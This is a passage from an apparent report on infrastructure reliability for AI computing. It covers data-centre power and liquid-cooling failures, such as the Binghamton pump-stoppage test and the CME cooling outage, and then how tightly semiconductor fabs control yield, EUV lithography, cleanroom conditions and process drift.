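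Two earlier failures show why the second path matters. In March 2022, a fault on the utility's side caused an explosion and a fire at a substation, and one of the two paths was out for two days. In September 2023, both transformers at another substation overheated, and restoring them took three months. No servers lost power in either case, because these older sites had other paths available, but a tent that depended on the failed equipment would have lost power.

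Building this way can still make sense for training. A training run can restart from a checkpoint, so a short outage wastes time but doesn't interrupt a service that people are using. Suppose a single supply path lets a site open three months earlier but adds two days of outage a year. Those outages would take about 45 years to cancel out the time gained. One failure like that of September 2023 would use up the whole gain, so the decision depends mainly on how likely the rare, long outages are.

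The damage can also spread beyond the tent. Meta divides the servers in each region into groups that can fail separately, and keeps enough spare capacity to lose one group. A tent holds ten groups, totalling 30 megawatts of servers, so a single fault can remove all ten and take down the region. If the region also holds data that other regions need, training can stop in several regions. Meta therefore places critical services in the sturdier buildings and uses software to move work elsewhere. When the remaining switches can't carry every building, Meta turns off the tent first.

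Power inside a tent runs through at least 14 smaller switches, three of which supply only the cooling and other mechanical equipment. Meta warns that, in the worst case, losing one of those three would stop the fans and pumps and put the whole site out of action, even though the servers would still have power.

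## Cooling and the seconds before overheating

A data centre can lose its cooling while its servers still have power. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the chips running through a power failure, but many sites don't connect their pumps and chillers to it. The chips then go on producing heat with no way to get rid of it. In a densely packed rack, they may have to slow down or switch off within seconds.

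### Why dense racks need liquid

An ordinary cloud rack draws 10 to 20 kilowatts, and fans can cool it. Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues, in *Parameters of performance*, put the usual limit of air cooling at 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Air cooling is limited because air holds very little heat. Removing 120 kilowatts with air that warms by 10°C would take about 10 cubic metres of air through the rack per second. Liquid coolant can do the same job at about three litres per second.

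Operators could spread the chips over more racks, but accelerators exchange data constantly and longer connections slow them down. Even a liquid-cooled rack needs some air cooling, because parts such as memory and power supplies often have no cold plate. ASHRAE Journal's *Liquid Cooling in Data Centers*, a podcast from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives a rule of thumb that liquid removes 80% of the heat and air the other 20%. In a 120-kilowatt rack, air would then have to remove 24 kilowatts, which is already within the range where air cooling reaches its limit.

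The coolant is usually water with 25% propylene glycol, an antifreeze. Pumps in the CDU push it through filters to a manifold, a pipe with many outlets, and hoses carry it from there to the cold plates. Inside each plate it flows through copper channels much narrower than a millimetre, which give it a large surface to absorb heat from. The warm coolant then returns to the CDU, which transfers the heat to the building's water.

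### How fast a rack warms up

While the coolant is flowing, it carries away heat according to a simple balance:

power = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by 1°C, about 3.9 kilojoules for this coolant. If all the heat of a 120-kilowatt rack goes into the liquid and the liquid warms by 10°C, then

mass flow = 120 / (3.9 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kilograms per second

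This is about 180 litres a minute. The coolant supplier Alliance Chemical gives 170 to 195 litres a minute for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, so the estimate is realistic.

How quickly the rack overheats without flow depends on its thermal inertia, the amount of heat it can absorb for each degree of warming. Suppose that the rack and its hoses hold 30 kilograms of coolant. If the flow stops and the chips keep working,

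warming rate = power / (mass × specific heat) = 120 / (30 × 3.9) ≈ 1°C per second

Some racks now exceed 200 kilowatts, according to *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz, 2026). With the same amount of coolant, a 200-kilowatt rack would warm by 1.7°C per second.

The chips heat up faster than this average, because most of the coolant is in pipes and hoses and can't reach them without a pump. Ko and colleagues estimate a chip's temperature in normal operation as

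chip temperature = coolant temperature + chip power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than the coolant the chip must be for each watt of heat it gives off. It depends on the coolant's flow and rises sharply when the flow stops. Heat then collects in the chip and its cold plate, which together have little mass.

Chips protect themselves from overheating by throttling, or lowering their clock speed to use less power. If that isn't enough, they shut down. Both responses interrupt work to avoid possible damage. But in a training run, a throttled chip falls behind the others and slows the whole job.

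### What happened when researchers stopped the pumps

The most detailed public test dates from 2017. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, used a rack of 14 servers at Binghamton University in New York State. The processors had rated powers of 80, 95 and 160 watts. The researchers switched off both coolant pumps and measured how long the 160-watt processors took to start throttling, at about 87°C:

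| Load on the processor | Coolant at 45°C | Coolant at 20°C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 25% | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Idle | 305 seconds | 353 seconds |

Starting with much colder coolant gained only 11 seconds at full load, and the amount of work mattered far more. Hot chips leak more current, which raised the fully loaded processor's power by about 6% and heated it slightly further before it throttled. Its temperature then levelled off. The 80-watt processors didn't throttle during a one-minute failure.

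Current accelerators draw 1,000 watts or more, so they should heat up much faster. At full load, the Binghamton processor used about 140 watts and warmed by about 26 degrees in 23 seconds. A 1,000-watt chip with the same thermal inertia and temperature margin would take only three or four seconds. This is a rough estimate, because larger chips have heavier cold plates and better contact with them. Their throttling limit is similar, at about 87°C for Nvidia's H100, according to Data Center Frontier's *CoolIT and Accelsius Push Data Center Liquid Cooling Limits*.

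According to ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals, liquid-cooled servers at full load throttle about 30 seconds after losing cooling. ASHRAE writes that air-cooled data centres could usually lose cooling for at least one minute, and often several, before servers had to slow down. The call also compares the 30 seconds with 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers, which exaggerates the difference somewhat because the longer figure is a time constant, the time a server takes to complete about 63% of its eventual change in temperature.

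The 30-second figure also comes from a study of processors of up to 160 watts, apparently the Binghamton one, so it isn't independent confirmation of that result. ASHRAE wants researchers to repeat such tests with chips of up to 1,000 watts, in a project that would start in April 2026 at the earliest. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* also says that shutdown follows within seconds of losing coolant flow, but Vertiv sells that power protection. Nobody appears to have published a measurement for current AI racks.

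### Four ways to spoil a cooling loop

A loop can also fail slowly if its liquid drifts outside its operating range. In May 2026, ASHRAE's TC 9.9 committee published a bulletin on the loops that connect CDUs to cold plates. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarises the four problems it covers. Each can go unnoticed when engineers first test the system and cause damage months later.

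1. **The wrong mixture.** Engineers choose pumps and heat exchangers for a particular coolant, usually the one with 25% glycol. A different concentration changes how thick the liquid is and how much heat it carries. The pumps then deliver a different flow and the heat exchanger works less well. Even filling the loop correctly can cause trouble, because a glycol mixture can partly separate if technicians fill the loop under vacuum. The committee therefore recommends laboratory tests after filling, after large top-ups and at regular intervals.

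2. **Trapped air.** Bubbles carry heat poorly, damage pumps and speed up corrosion. Dissolved air leaves the liquid most readily when it is hot, and a new loop may not get hot until the computers are working hard. Air problems can therefore appear weeks after the system starts up. Vents at every high point and an air separator on the warm return pipe help to remove it.

3. **Unprotected steel.** A thin film of chromium oxide protects stainless steel from rust. Welding and grinding destroy it, so technicians have to clean the metal and restore the film with a chemical treatment. If they don't, iron gets into the coolant and clogs the narrow channels in the cold plates. A single untreated part can put the whole system at risk.

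4. **Too much pressure.** Pressure can rise while technicians fill or flush the loop, or when they connect and disconnect equipment. The bulletin recommends calculating the pressure in all of these situations and setting relief valves below the maximum that the computing equipment can take. It also points to an international safety standard that requires a test at 1.5 times the rated maximum pressure.

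For Nvidia's hardware, the supplier Alliance Chemical gives a coolant flow of about 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt, a maximum particle size of 50 micrometres (roughly the width of a hair) and a pH between 7.5 and 9. The manufacturer's requirements take priority over both these figures and ASHRAE's limits.

Dirty coolant can make many racks fail at once, since one loop feeds them all. A spare pump wouldn't help, because it would circulate the same coolant with the same iron particles in it. ASHRAE's engineers add that responsibility for the loop has become harder to assign. A single vendor used to supply the servers, pumps and pipes, but now several companies may own or maintain parts of one loop, each with its own rules for the coolant.

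### Leaks

A leak can reduce the flow of coolant and can wet the electronics. Some coolants don't conduct electricity, and a leak of one of these shouldn't cause an electrical failure, according to the Open Compute Project's *ACS Cold Plate Leak Detection and Intervention*. Water with glycol does conduct, so it can cause a short circuit.

The weak points in liquid cooling are joints, hoses and the connectors that technicians plug in and unplug. TweakTown, citing the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported leaks in early versions of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which cost about $3 million each, and attributed them to connectors, hoses and branch pipes from outside suppliers. Suppliers found the problem before mass production.

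Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers told DCD that liquid cooling was more complicated than air cooling and could fail in more ways, but that the company, which had over 200 megawatts of liquid-cooled capacity in the US, had not had a major failure. NTT builds two loops with valves between them, so staff can shut off a leaking part and supply the racks from the other loop. At a site with only one loop, a leak can force staff to shut down everything the loop cools.

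### Outages that began in the cooling plant

On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than 10 hours on the markets of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose, passing 38°C according to GRC Report's *CME Data Center Adds Cooling Safeguards After 10-Hour Meltdown Jars Global Markets*.

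The operators of this site had hours of warning, unlike in the Binghamton chip test. According to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), which is based on a confidential report, the technical problems began about 12 hours before the outage. CME had a backup site but didn't switch to it, because the first information suggested the disruption would be short. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment (Fortune, 2025).

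The company later added more redundancy to the cooling system. This gives staff more time to correct a mistake, but a wrong procedure can affect the spare equipment too. Carrier Management (2025) describes the site as about 20 years old and lacking automation for some critical functions, so better controls might have helped more than the added redundancy.

At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, an inverter blew in the backup power system (UPS). The inverter turns battery power into alternating current, and its failure shut down all the chillers and water pumps (Brookhaven National Laboratory, 2025). Staff began switching off computers to reduce the heat. Electricians connected the affected circuits directly to the grid, then restarted the cooling and finally the computers. When it published its first account, the laboratory did not yet know how long the repair would take or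 why one failed unit had stopped all the cooling equipment.

Neither site was a large AI cluster, and cooling rarely interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job. But these two outages, like Google's in London and the Netherlands, affected a large part of a site at once, so a few spare servers wouldn't have been enough.

### Keeping the pumps running and the water cold

After a power failure, the pumps can restart much sooner than the chillers. Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* modelled the restart of an air-cooled site with several chillers:

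| Time after the power fails | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The first generator supplies power |
| 20 seconds | Pumps and fans have power again |
| 30 seconds | Water and air are flowing again |
| 45 seconds | All the chillers have power again |
| 7 minutes 30 seconds | All the chillers are at full output |
| 8 minutes 30 seconds | Water at its normal temperature reaches the cooling units |

Servers in an air-cooled room could survive 30 seconds without flow. On this timetable, however, the Binghamton processor would have throttled before the water moved again, and a 1,000-watt chip would probably have throttled before the generator started. A liquid-cooled site therefore has to keep the coolant moving for the first half minute and keep it cold for the next eight minutes.

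Alkharabsheh and colleagues recommend putting the pumps on UPS power, which solves the first problem. ASHRAE writes that pumps and chillers typically have no UPS. Vertiv warns that a UPS designed for servers may not suit pumps, whose motors can draw 1.2 to 1.5 times their normal current when they start. The Brookhaven outage shows that if all the pumps depend on the same UPS, its failure can also stop the cooling.

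Spare pumps protect against mechanical faults. The Binghamton rack had two pumps running, and when the researchers switched one off, the flow fell by 32% but the tested processor warmed by less than one degree. They calculated that even a full rack of 42 servers would have stayed below the throttling limit. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes that sites typically install one more CDU than they need. Neither measure helps if all the pumps lose power at once.

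Chillers use too much power to run on batteries for long, so keeping the coolant cold takes storage, such as a tank of chilled water. The tank would need about 1.5 tonnes of water to absorb the heat of a 120-kilowatt rack for eight and a half minutes while warming by 10°C. A 100-megawatt site would need about 1,200 tonnes, or half an Olympic swimming pool. These are upper estimates, because the chillers start to help before they reach full output.

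*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) compares these measures in a computer model of a site that loses all grid power. With neither UPS support for the cooling nor storage, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Backup power for the pumps and fans delayed the rise. Storage made the biggest difference, and with it the water reaching the CDUs stayed within limits throughout. The model's water temperatures were within 0.2°C of those in a test at the real site. Wild's employer, the engineering firm Cundall, sells this kind of modelling, though the physics supports the result.

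Storage also makes restarting easier. Wild describes sites in Sydney where the chillers restarted but shut down again within minutes, because the water had become so hot that the pressure inside them rose too high.

Reducing the load is another way to gain time. When Alkharabsheh and colleagues removed the workload from an overheating processor, its temperature stayed within safe limits even though the coolant was still not moving. Software at a training site could pause the job, but it would have to react within a second or two. If the chips' power then fell by 80%, as an H100's does when it stops calculating, they would have several times as long before overheating.

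### Heatwaves and warmer coolant

Hot weather threatens the outdoor part of the system. A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, and in practice the water stays several degrees warmer. If a site's dry coolers can get water within 10 degrees of the air temperature, they can supply water at 30°C only when it is 20°C or cooler outside, but they can supply water at 45°C when it is up to 35°C outside. On hotter days the site needs chillers or evaporating water, and every unit is exposed to the same heat. Heat affected Google's London site in this way in 2022, whereas the company's Dutch outage in July 2026 had an electrical cause.

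Warmer coolant therefore protects against heatwaves but leaves less time if the pumps stop. The Binghamton results suggest that it is usually still the better choice, because it shortened that time by 11 seconds at full load, and a UPS can keep the pumps running for much longer than that. A site without chillers also avoids most of the eight-minute restart, because dry coolers need only fans and pumps.

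Chips that use more power need cooler coolant. With a thermal resistance of 0.03°C per watt, a 1,000-watt chip runs 30 degrees above its coolant and a 1,500-watt chip 45 degrees above. To stay below 87°C, the 1,500-watt chip would need coolant no warmer than 42°C. ASHRAE's engineers expect coolant temperatures to fall for this reason. They also say contracts push temperatures down further, because the chip's user, the data centre's owner and the designer each add a safety margin. Better cold plates can allow warmer coolant by lowering the thermal resistance, and Nvidia has designed its newer Rubin systems for coolant at up to 45°C.

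How much protection a site should buy depends on what its computers do. Davis (2025) argues in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* that full redundancy is usually too expensive or impractical in liquid cooling, and that AI training can manage without it because a job can lose a server and continue from a checkpoint. This is convincing for a blocked cold plate or a single leaking hose, but less so for a CDU that serves several racks of 72 GPUs each, because the job would need hundreds of spare GPUs to continue at full size.

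## Why chipmaking tolerates so little variation

A data centre that overheats can usually shut down and start again with the same hardware. A fab has less room for error, because a wafer keeps the result of every step. If a line comes out too thin in the first month, the fab builds the following months' work on top of it, and the chip may not fail until the final test.

### A thousand steps on one wafer

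Chipmakers first build the transistors at the surface of the silicon, then the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Most layers go through much the same cycle:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, such as a metal or an insulator.
2. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive material.
3. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist. The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that carries an enlarged version of it.
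4. A liquid developer dissolves part of the resist. With the most common type, this is the part that the light has reached.
5. An etching machine removes the film wherever no resist covers it.
6. Cleaning machines strip off the remaining resist and wash away residues. Some layers also need polishing.

An advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps and 50 to 100 masks, according to Averroes' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*. Other counts differ, partly because some include every rinse and measurement as a step. ALKU's *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency* gives an average of 12 weeks for making a wafer, 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and up to 26 weeks from order to delivery. ALKU is a staffing firm, so these figures are rough.

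If 1,000 steps take 16 weeks, each takes 2.7 hours on average. But a modern lithography machine can expose a batch of 25 wafers in about seven minutes, so wafers must spend much of their time waiting or travelling between machines.

The long production time also means that a fab always contains a large amount of unfinished work:

wafers in the fab = wafers started per day × days in the fab

A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a day and takes 16 weeks to finish each one has 112,000 wafers in progress. If a faulty machine damages wafers in a way that only the final test reveals, it can keep damaging them for weeks.

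### How small errors add up

If each of 1,000 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time and one failure ruins the product, 37% of products survive (0.999^1000). At 99.99% per step, 90% survive. A 99.9% success rate per step is therefore far too low for a fab, though it would be excellent in a process with ten steps.

A step can also succeed on most of the wafer and fail in a few places. Engineers therefore count fatal defects per square centimetre. If the defects fall at random, the yield (the share of chips that work) is the chance that a chip has none:

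yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)

Large chips suffer most, and accelerators are among the largest chips:

| Chip area | Fatal defects per cm² | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 cm² | 0.05 | 67% |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% |
| 8 cm² | 0.2 | 20% |

A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 65 chips of 8 cm². At 0.1 fatal defects per cm², about 29 of them work, and at 0.2, only about 13 do. Even the lower density is hard to achieve, because it allows only about 71 fatal defects across the wafer's 707 cm², or less than one for each of 80 layers.

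Real defects often cluster, for example along a scratch. The formula then underestimates the yield, because several defects hit the same chip and leave other chips intact.

### Selling chips with parts switched off

An accelerator contains many copies of the same computing unit, so it can still be useful with a few switched off. According to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*, Nvidia sold all its A100 and H100 GPUs with about 10% of the chip disabled.

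This can recover a large part of the loss. Suppose the repeated units take up 80% of an 8 cm² chip and the manufacturer can switch off up to a tenth of them if they are faulty. At 0.1 defects per cm², a chip almost never has more faulty units than that. It is lost only if a defect hits the remaining 1.6 cm², so the yield rises from 45% to e^(−0.16), or 85%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because manufacturers can also use the allowance to switch off units that work but are too slow or use too much power.

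Spare units help because random defects rarely hit many units at once. If a machine etches the whole wafer too deeply, all the units on every chip can be faulty, and switching off the bad ones no longer saves the chip. This is a common-mode failure, as when a heatwave affects the main and spare cooling units together.

Another remedy is to make smaller chips and join them in one package. Two chips of 4 cm² hold as much silicon as one of 8 cm², but 67% of the small chips work, and the manufacturer can test them before joining them and throw away only the bad ones. The newest lithography machines give designers another reason to use smaller chips. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) explains that these machines print an area of at most 26 by 16.5 millimetres at a time, half the previous maximum. IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, publishes it as part of a roadmap that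 chipmakers and their suppliers work on together.

### The process window of one step

The process window is the range of settings within which a step produces working chips. In lithography, the settings include the dose, which is the light energy reaching each square centimetre of resist, and the focus, which depends on the wafer's height.

The image of a line has slightly blurred edges, where the light fades gradually from bright to dark. The developer removes the resist wherever the dose exceeds a certain threshold. More light pushes the edges of this region further into the dark area, so the line that remains is thinner. For small changes,

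change in line width (%) = (2 / S) × change in dose (%)

where S measures how steeply the light fades at the edge, relative to the width of the line. If S is 2, a dose that is 5% too high makes a 13-nanometre line 5% thinner. That is 0.65 nanometres, the width of about three silicon atoms.

If the wafer is slightly too high or too low, the image blurs and S falls. At an S of 1, the same dose error changes the width by 10%. If the chip works only when the line is within 10% of its intended width, the dose can be wrong by 10% when the image is sharp, but by only 5% when it is blurred. An error in focus therefore leaves less room for errors in dose.

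The range of heights at which the image is sharp is called the depth of focus. It is roughly

depth of focus ≈ wavelength / NA²

Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light a lithography machine's optics collect. As NA rises, the finest lines the machine can print get thinner in proportion to 1/NA, but the depth of focus, which is the range of heights where the image stays sharp, shrinks in proportion to 1/NA². Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The standard ones have an NA of 0.33 and can print lines about 26 nanometres apart, measured from one line to the next. Machines with an NA of 0.55 can reach about 16 nanometres, according to HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography*. The lines get 38% closer together, but the depth of focus, calculated as wavelength divided by NA², shrinks by 64%, from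 124 to 45 nanometres. Intel already uses the newer machines for some layers of its Panther Lake processors.

### Random errors within the window

Even with perfect settings, some features come out wrong, because light arrives as separate particles called photons. An EUV photon carries so much energy that a given dose contains relatively few of them. Suppose the dose is 30 millijoules per cm² and the resist absorbs a fifth of the light. A square 13 nanometres wide then absorbs about 690 photons on average. The number varies at random by about the square root of the average, which is 26 photons, or 3.8%. Tripling the dose would reduce the variation to 2.2%.

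A variation of 3.8% is well inside the permitted 10%, but a chip has so many features that very unlikely deviations still occur somewhere. These can cause a missing contact or a bridge between two lines. Chen estimates in *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process* that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a line breaking at any one place corresponds to about one defect per cm². If every such defect were fatal, 0.03% of 8 cm² chips would work.

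Such defects also set both a minimum and a maximum dose. Chen (2025) describes the edges of this dose window as "cliffs", where the number of defects changes sharply. Raising the dose to avoid one kind of defect eventually makes another kind common.

IEEE's lithography roadmap projected in 2022 that the dose of light would have to rise about threefold over four generations of chips to control random errors, and its 2023 update reported that the industry was following that projection. The roadmap also projects that chipmakers will eventually stack transistors on top of each other, which requires more critical layers. The defect rate per exposure would then have to fall about tenfold with each generation, many times faster than it has been falling.

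### Inside an EUV machine

Current AI accelerators use chips from generations that need EUV lithography, according to the OECD. The light comes from droplets of molten tin. ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, describes one version in which a generator shoots 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second, so the droplets are 1.4 millimetres apart and a new one arrives every 20 microseconds.

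A weak laser pulse flattens each tin droplet into a disc, and a stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma at about 500,000°C, which gives off EUV light. A droplet travels 70 micrometres in one microsecond, so if a pulse is even one microsecond late, the tin is in the wrong place. If pulses miss, the wafer receives too low a dose of light.

The EUV machine has to work in a near-vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. It also needs a flow of hydrogen, which keeps tin particles away from the laser optics, according to *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* by TRUMPF, the company that makes the lasers.

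Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses, and even the mask is a mirror. Each mirror has many thin layers and reflects at most about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3% is left.

Optics gives an estimate of how smooth the mirrors must be. By a standard rule, an image is close to perfect if the errors in the light waves average no more than a fourteenth of a wavelength, which for EUV is 0.96 nanometres. A bump on a mirror shifts the wave by twice its height, because the light travels the extra distance in both directions. In a standard EUV machine, six mirrors project the pattern from the mask to the wafer. If their errors are independent, they combine as a square root:

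2 × height of the errors × √6 = 0.96 nanometres

The surface of each mirror can therefore deviate from its ideal shape by only about 0.2 nanometres on average, roughly the width of an atom. This calculation does not account for errors elsewhere in the machine, so the real mirrors have to be even more accurate.

The wafer lies on a moving table called the wafer stage. The machine prints each area by sweeping a narrow strip of light across it, while the mask moves in step with the wafer. Standard machines shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, so the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Figures in heise online's *EUV Lithography* imply that ASML's NXE:3800E processes about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. A wafer needs about 80 exposures, which leaves 0.2 seconds for each, including the movement to the next area. During each sweep, the wafer's surface has to stay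 within about 60 nanometres of the ideal height.

Small temperature changes also matter at this scale. Silicon expands by 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so a 300-millimetre wafer that warms by 0.01°C grows by about 8 nanometres, more than half the width of a 13-nanometre line. The machine can measure marks on the wafer and correct for even expansion, but uneven expansion is harder to correct. The EUV light itself heats the wafer, mask and mirrors as they absorb it.

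### Uptime and more powerful light sources

Keeping such a machine running was difficult at first. In the year before smartphones with EUV chips went on sale, TRUMPF described uptime as rising steadily to 90%, which means a machine is out of action for about 36 days a year. Reliability has improved since, according to IEEE's lithography roadmap.

The roadmap also discusses replacing the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that produces light. One such laser could supply several lithography machines, but a failure would stop all of them, so it would have to be available close to 100% of the time.

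ASML is meanwhile making its existing EUV light source more powerful. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the company has tested a 1,000-watt version. IEEE put the level achieved in 2023 at 600 watts. ASML expects the new source to be ready for mass production by 2030 and to raise the speed to 330 wafers an hour, according to heise online. A fab could use the extra light to give each wafer a higher dose, which would reduce random errors but give up some or all of the added speed.

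### Limits on air, water and vibration

The conditions around the machines need control too. ASHRAE's *Clean Spaces* lists temperature, humidity, particles, gases, static electricity, sound and vibration among the things that a cleanroom may have to control. Numerical limits for several of these appear in IEEE's *Factory Integration* (2023) and IEEE's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), two other parts of the industry roadmap:

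| Condition | Recommended limit or target |
|---|---|
| Particles in the main cleanroom | ISO Class 6 |
| Floor vibration near sensitive machines | 6.25 micrometres per second |
| Floor vibration elsewhere | 50 micrometres per second |
| Electric field at the surface of a chrome mask | Zero |
| Acidic and basic gases near inspection machines | 1 to 2 parts per billion |
| Hydrogen peroxide in rinsing water | 3 parts per billion |
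| Particles of 7 to 10 nanometres left by rinsing water | Fewer than 5 per wafer |

ISO Class 6 allows 35,200 particles of half a micrometre or larger in a cubic metre of air, about a thousandth as many as in ordinary room air. That is still far too dirty for an open wafer, so wafers travel in sealed boxes that machines open only inside small enclosures with much cleaner air.

Machines also need their own protection from vibration. A floor vibrating ten times a second at a speed of 6.25 micrometres per second shifts by about 100 nanometres, nearly eight times the width of a 13-nanometre line, so a lithography machine has to isolate the wafer from most of that movement. IEEE suggests that improving the isolation in each machine may cost less than making the whole building steadier.

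The air in a fab can be too humid or too dry. Moist air reacts with some wafer surfaces, while very dry air lets static electricity build up, which attracts particles and can damage chips and masks. Weak electric fields can also slowly distort the pattern on a chrome mask, and staff may not notice until the fab has made defective chips.

The gases that contaminate wafers come mainly from the fab's own chemicals and materials. In the 1990s, chipmakers introduced resists, or light-sensitive coatings, in which light produces an acid. Traces of ammonia in the cleanroom air neutralised the acid and distorted the lines. According to IEEE's chapter on yield, fabs solved this and similar problems only after they had begun to lose chips.

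### Water that is too clean to measure

Fabs rinse wafers with water so pure that most contaminants are near or below the limit of what instruments can detect. But particles as small as 3 to 3.5 nanometres across can now ruin an advanced chip. The particle counters in common use only detect particles down to about 20 nanometres, which have 200 to 300 times the volume of the smallest harmful ones. Even the most advanced filters have pores larger than the smallest harmful particles, so some may get through.

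Some of the contamination comes from the purification equipment. Beads of resin remove dissolved salts from the water, but they also release large organic molecules. These can pass through the filters and form particles when the wafer dries. In IEEE's experiments, about 3,300 of these molecular particles per millilitre of water left one particle on a wafer. The roadmap sets a target of about 20,000 per millilitre to keep the count below five per wafer. The ultraviolet lamps that destroy other organic molecules also produce hydrogen peroxide, which may roughen the silicon at 10 parts per billion.

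Because fabs can't count the smallest particles, they test filters and resin before installing them and measure larger particles further upstream. They then estimate the number of small particles from the number of large ones. IEEE warns that nobody has shown that a count of 100-nanometre particles can be used to estimate the number of 10-nanometre ones.

### How long a wafer can wait

Some steps have to follow each other quickly because a freshly cleaned surface reacts with the air. IEEE modelled how long silicon can sit between steps before the oxygen on its surface exceeds the limit of 10 billion atoms per cm², or about one for every 70,000 silicon atoms at the surface.

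| Surroundings | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| Humid cleanroom air, bare silicon | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Ozone at 5 parts per billion | 1 to 10 seconds |
| Ozone at 1 part per billion | 5 to 50 seconds |
| Ozone at 0.1 parts per billion | 50 to 500 seconds |
| Dry gas with a little oxygen, silicon covered with hydrogen | More than 48 hours |

Fabs usually set the limit for ozone near the wafer at 1 part per billion or higher, which allows a waiting time of less than a minute. In the last row, a layer of hydrogen atoms on the silicon and a dry gas around it extend that time from seconds to days. Fabs therefore fill wafer-carrying boxes with clean, dry gas.

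These figures come from a model, and the limit applies to the most sensitive steps, such as forming the part of a transistor that switches it on and off. IEEE based the limit on long-term reliability. A chip with too many of these impurities can pass all the factory's tests and then fail after years of use, which is one way hardware could develop the silent errors described earlier.

### Constant measurement and correction

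Chipmaking machines change over months of use as parts wear and residues build up, and each batch of chemicals differs slightly. Fabs therefore measure wafers between steps and adjust the machines, in some cases after every wafer.

Suppose that an etching machine removes 0.1% more material from each wafer than from the one before. Without correction, it would be 10% off after 100 wafers. If the control software corrects 30% of the latest error before each new wafer, the error stops growing at

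remaining error = drift per wafer / share corrected = 0.1% / 0.3 = 0.33%

If the software corrected the whole error each time, it would remove the drift faster, but it would also pass all the random variation in each measurement on to the next wafer.

A later step can sometimes correct an error from an earlier one. If the lines in the resist are slightly too wide, the etching machine can run a little longer to thin them. This works only before the fab has etched the wafer, because the fab can't put back material it has removed.

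Measuring every wafer after every step would take too long. IEEE's chapter on factories describes a method called virtual metrology, in which software predicts the result of a step from the machine's readings, such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. Other software checks the same readings for signs of a fault, so the fab can stop a machine before it ruins more wafers.

Fabs also have many machines of the same type, some with several chambers, and try to make them all give the same result. The manufacturer can supply readings from a properly working machine for comparison. If the machines match, a wafer can go to whichever is free, and the others can take over when one fails. If they don't, a wafer from a mismatched chamber may fall outside the range the next step can handle.

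### Does tight control make a fab robust?

One could argue that fabs are robust, because an easily disrupted factory could not keep a thousand steps within very narrow limits, day and night, and sell the resulting chips in huge numbers.

This is right about the disturbances fabs deal with every day. Slow drift, worn parts and small differences between batches rarely ruin many wafers, because instruments detect them and machines can correct them. Some limits are no longer difficult to meet. IEEE lists the vibration and cleanroom air limits as settled, and suggests relaxing the cleanroom standard to ISO Class 7, which allows ten times as many particles, to save energy. Sealed boxes and enclosures have made the wafer less dependent on the room around it.

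The argument is weaker for contamination that instruments can't detect. IEEE reports that defects on wafers often increase while the particle counters in the chemical supply show no change. Even when a counter detects a change, the contaminated chemical may already have reached the wafers. Engineers then have to work backwards from the defects to the cause while other wafers continue through the fab.

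Feedback can also correct only small errors. Software can change an exposure by a few percent, but it can't correct for a laser that has lost power or a pump that has stopped. The instruments, filters and air handling all run on electricity, so a power failure can disrupt the controlled conditions and shut down the equipment needed to restore them at the same time.

Closer control can add a new weakness, because a fab that adjusts every machine after every wafer depends on the software and network that carry the measurements. IEEE warns that single points of failure do more harm in such an integrated factory, and that one failed program can stop the whole fab.

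## What stops a fab, and how long it takes to restart

A fab that stops for an hour usually loses much more than an hour's production. The stoppage ruins some of the wafers in progress, and engineers have to check the machines before they can process good wafers again.

### What a stoppage does to wafers and machines

A wafer in a sealed box can often wait, unless its next step has one of the short time limits described earlier. Wafers inside a machine are at greater risk. If the power fails while a machine is depositing a film, the film comes out too thin. If a robot stops while wafers are in an etching bath, the liquid keeps dissolving material. Engineers can't always finish an interrupted step later, because the surface may have reacted with air.

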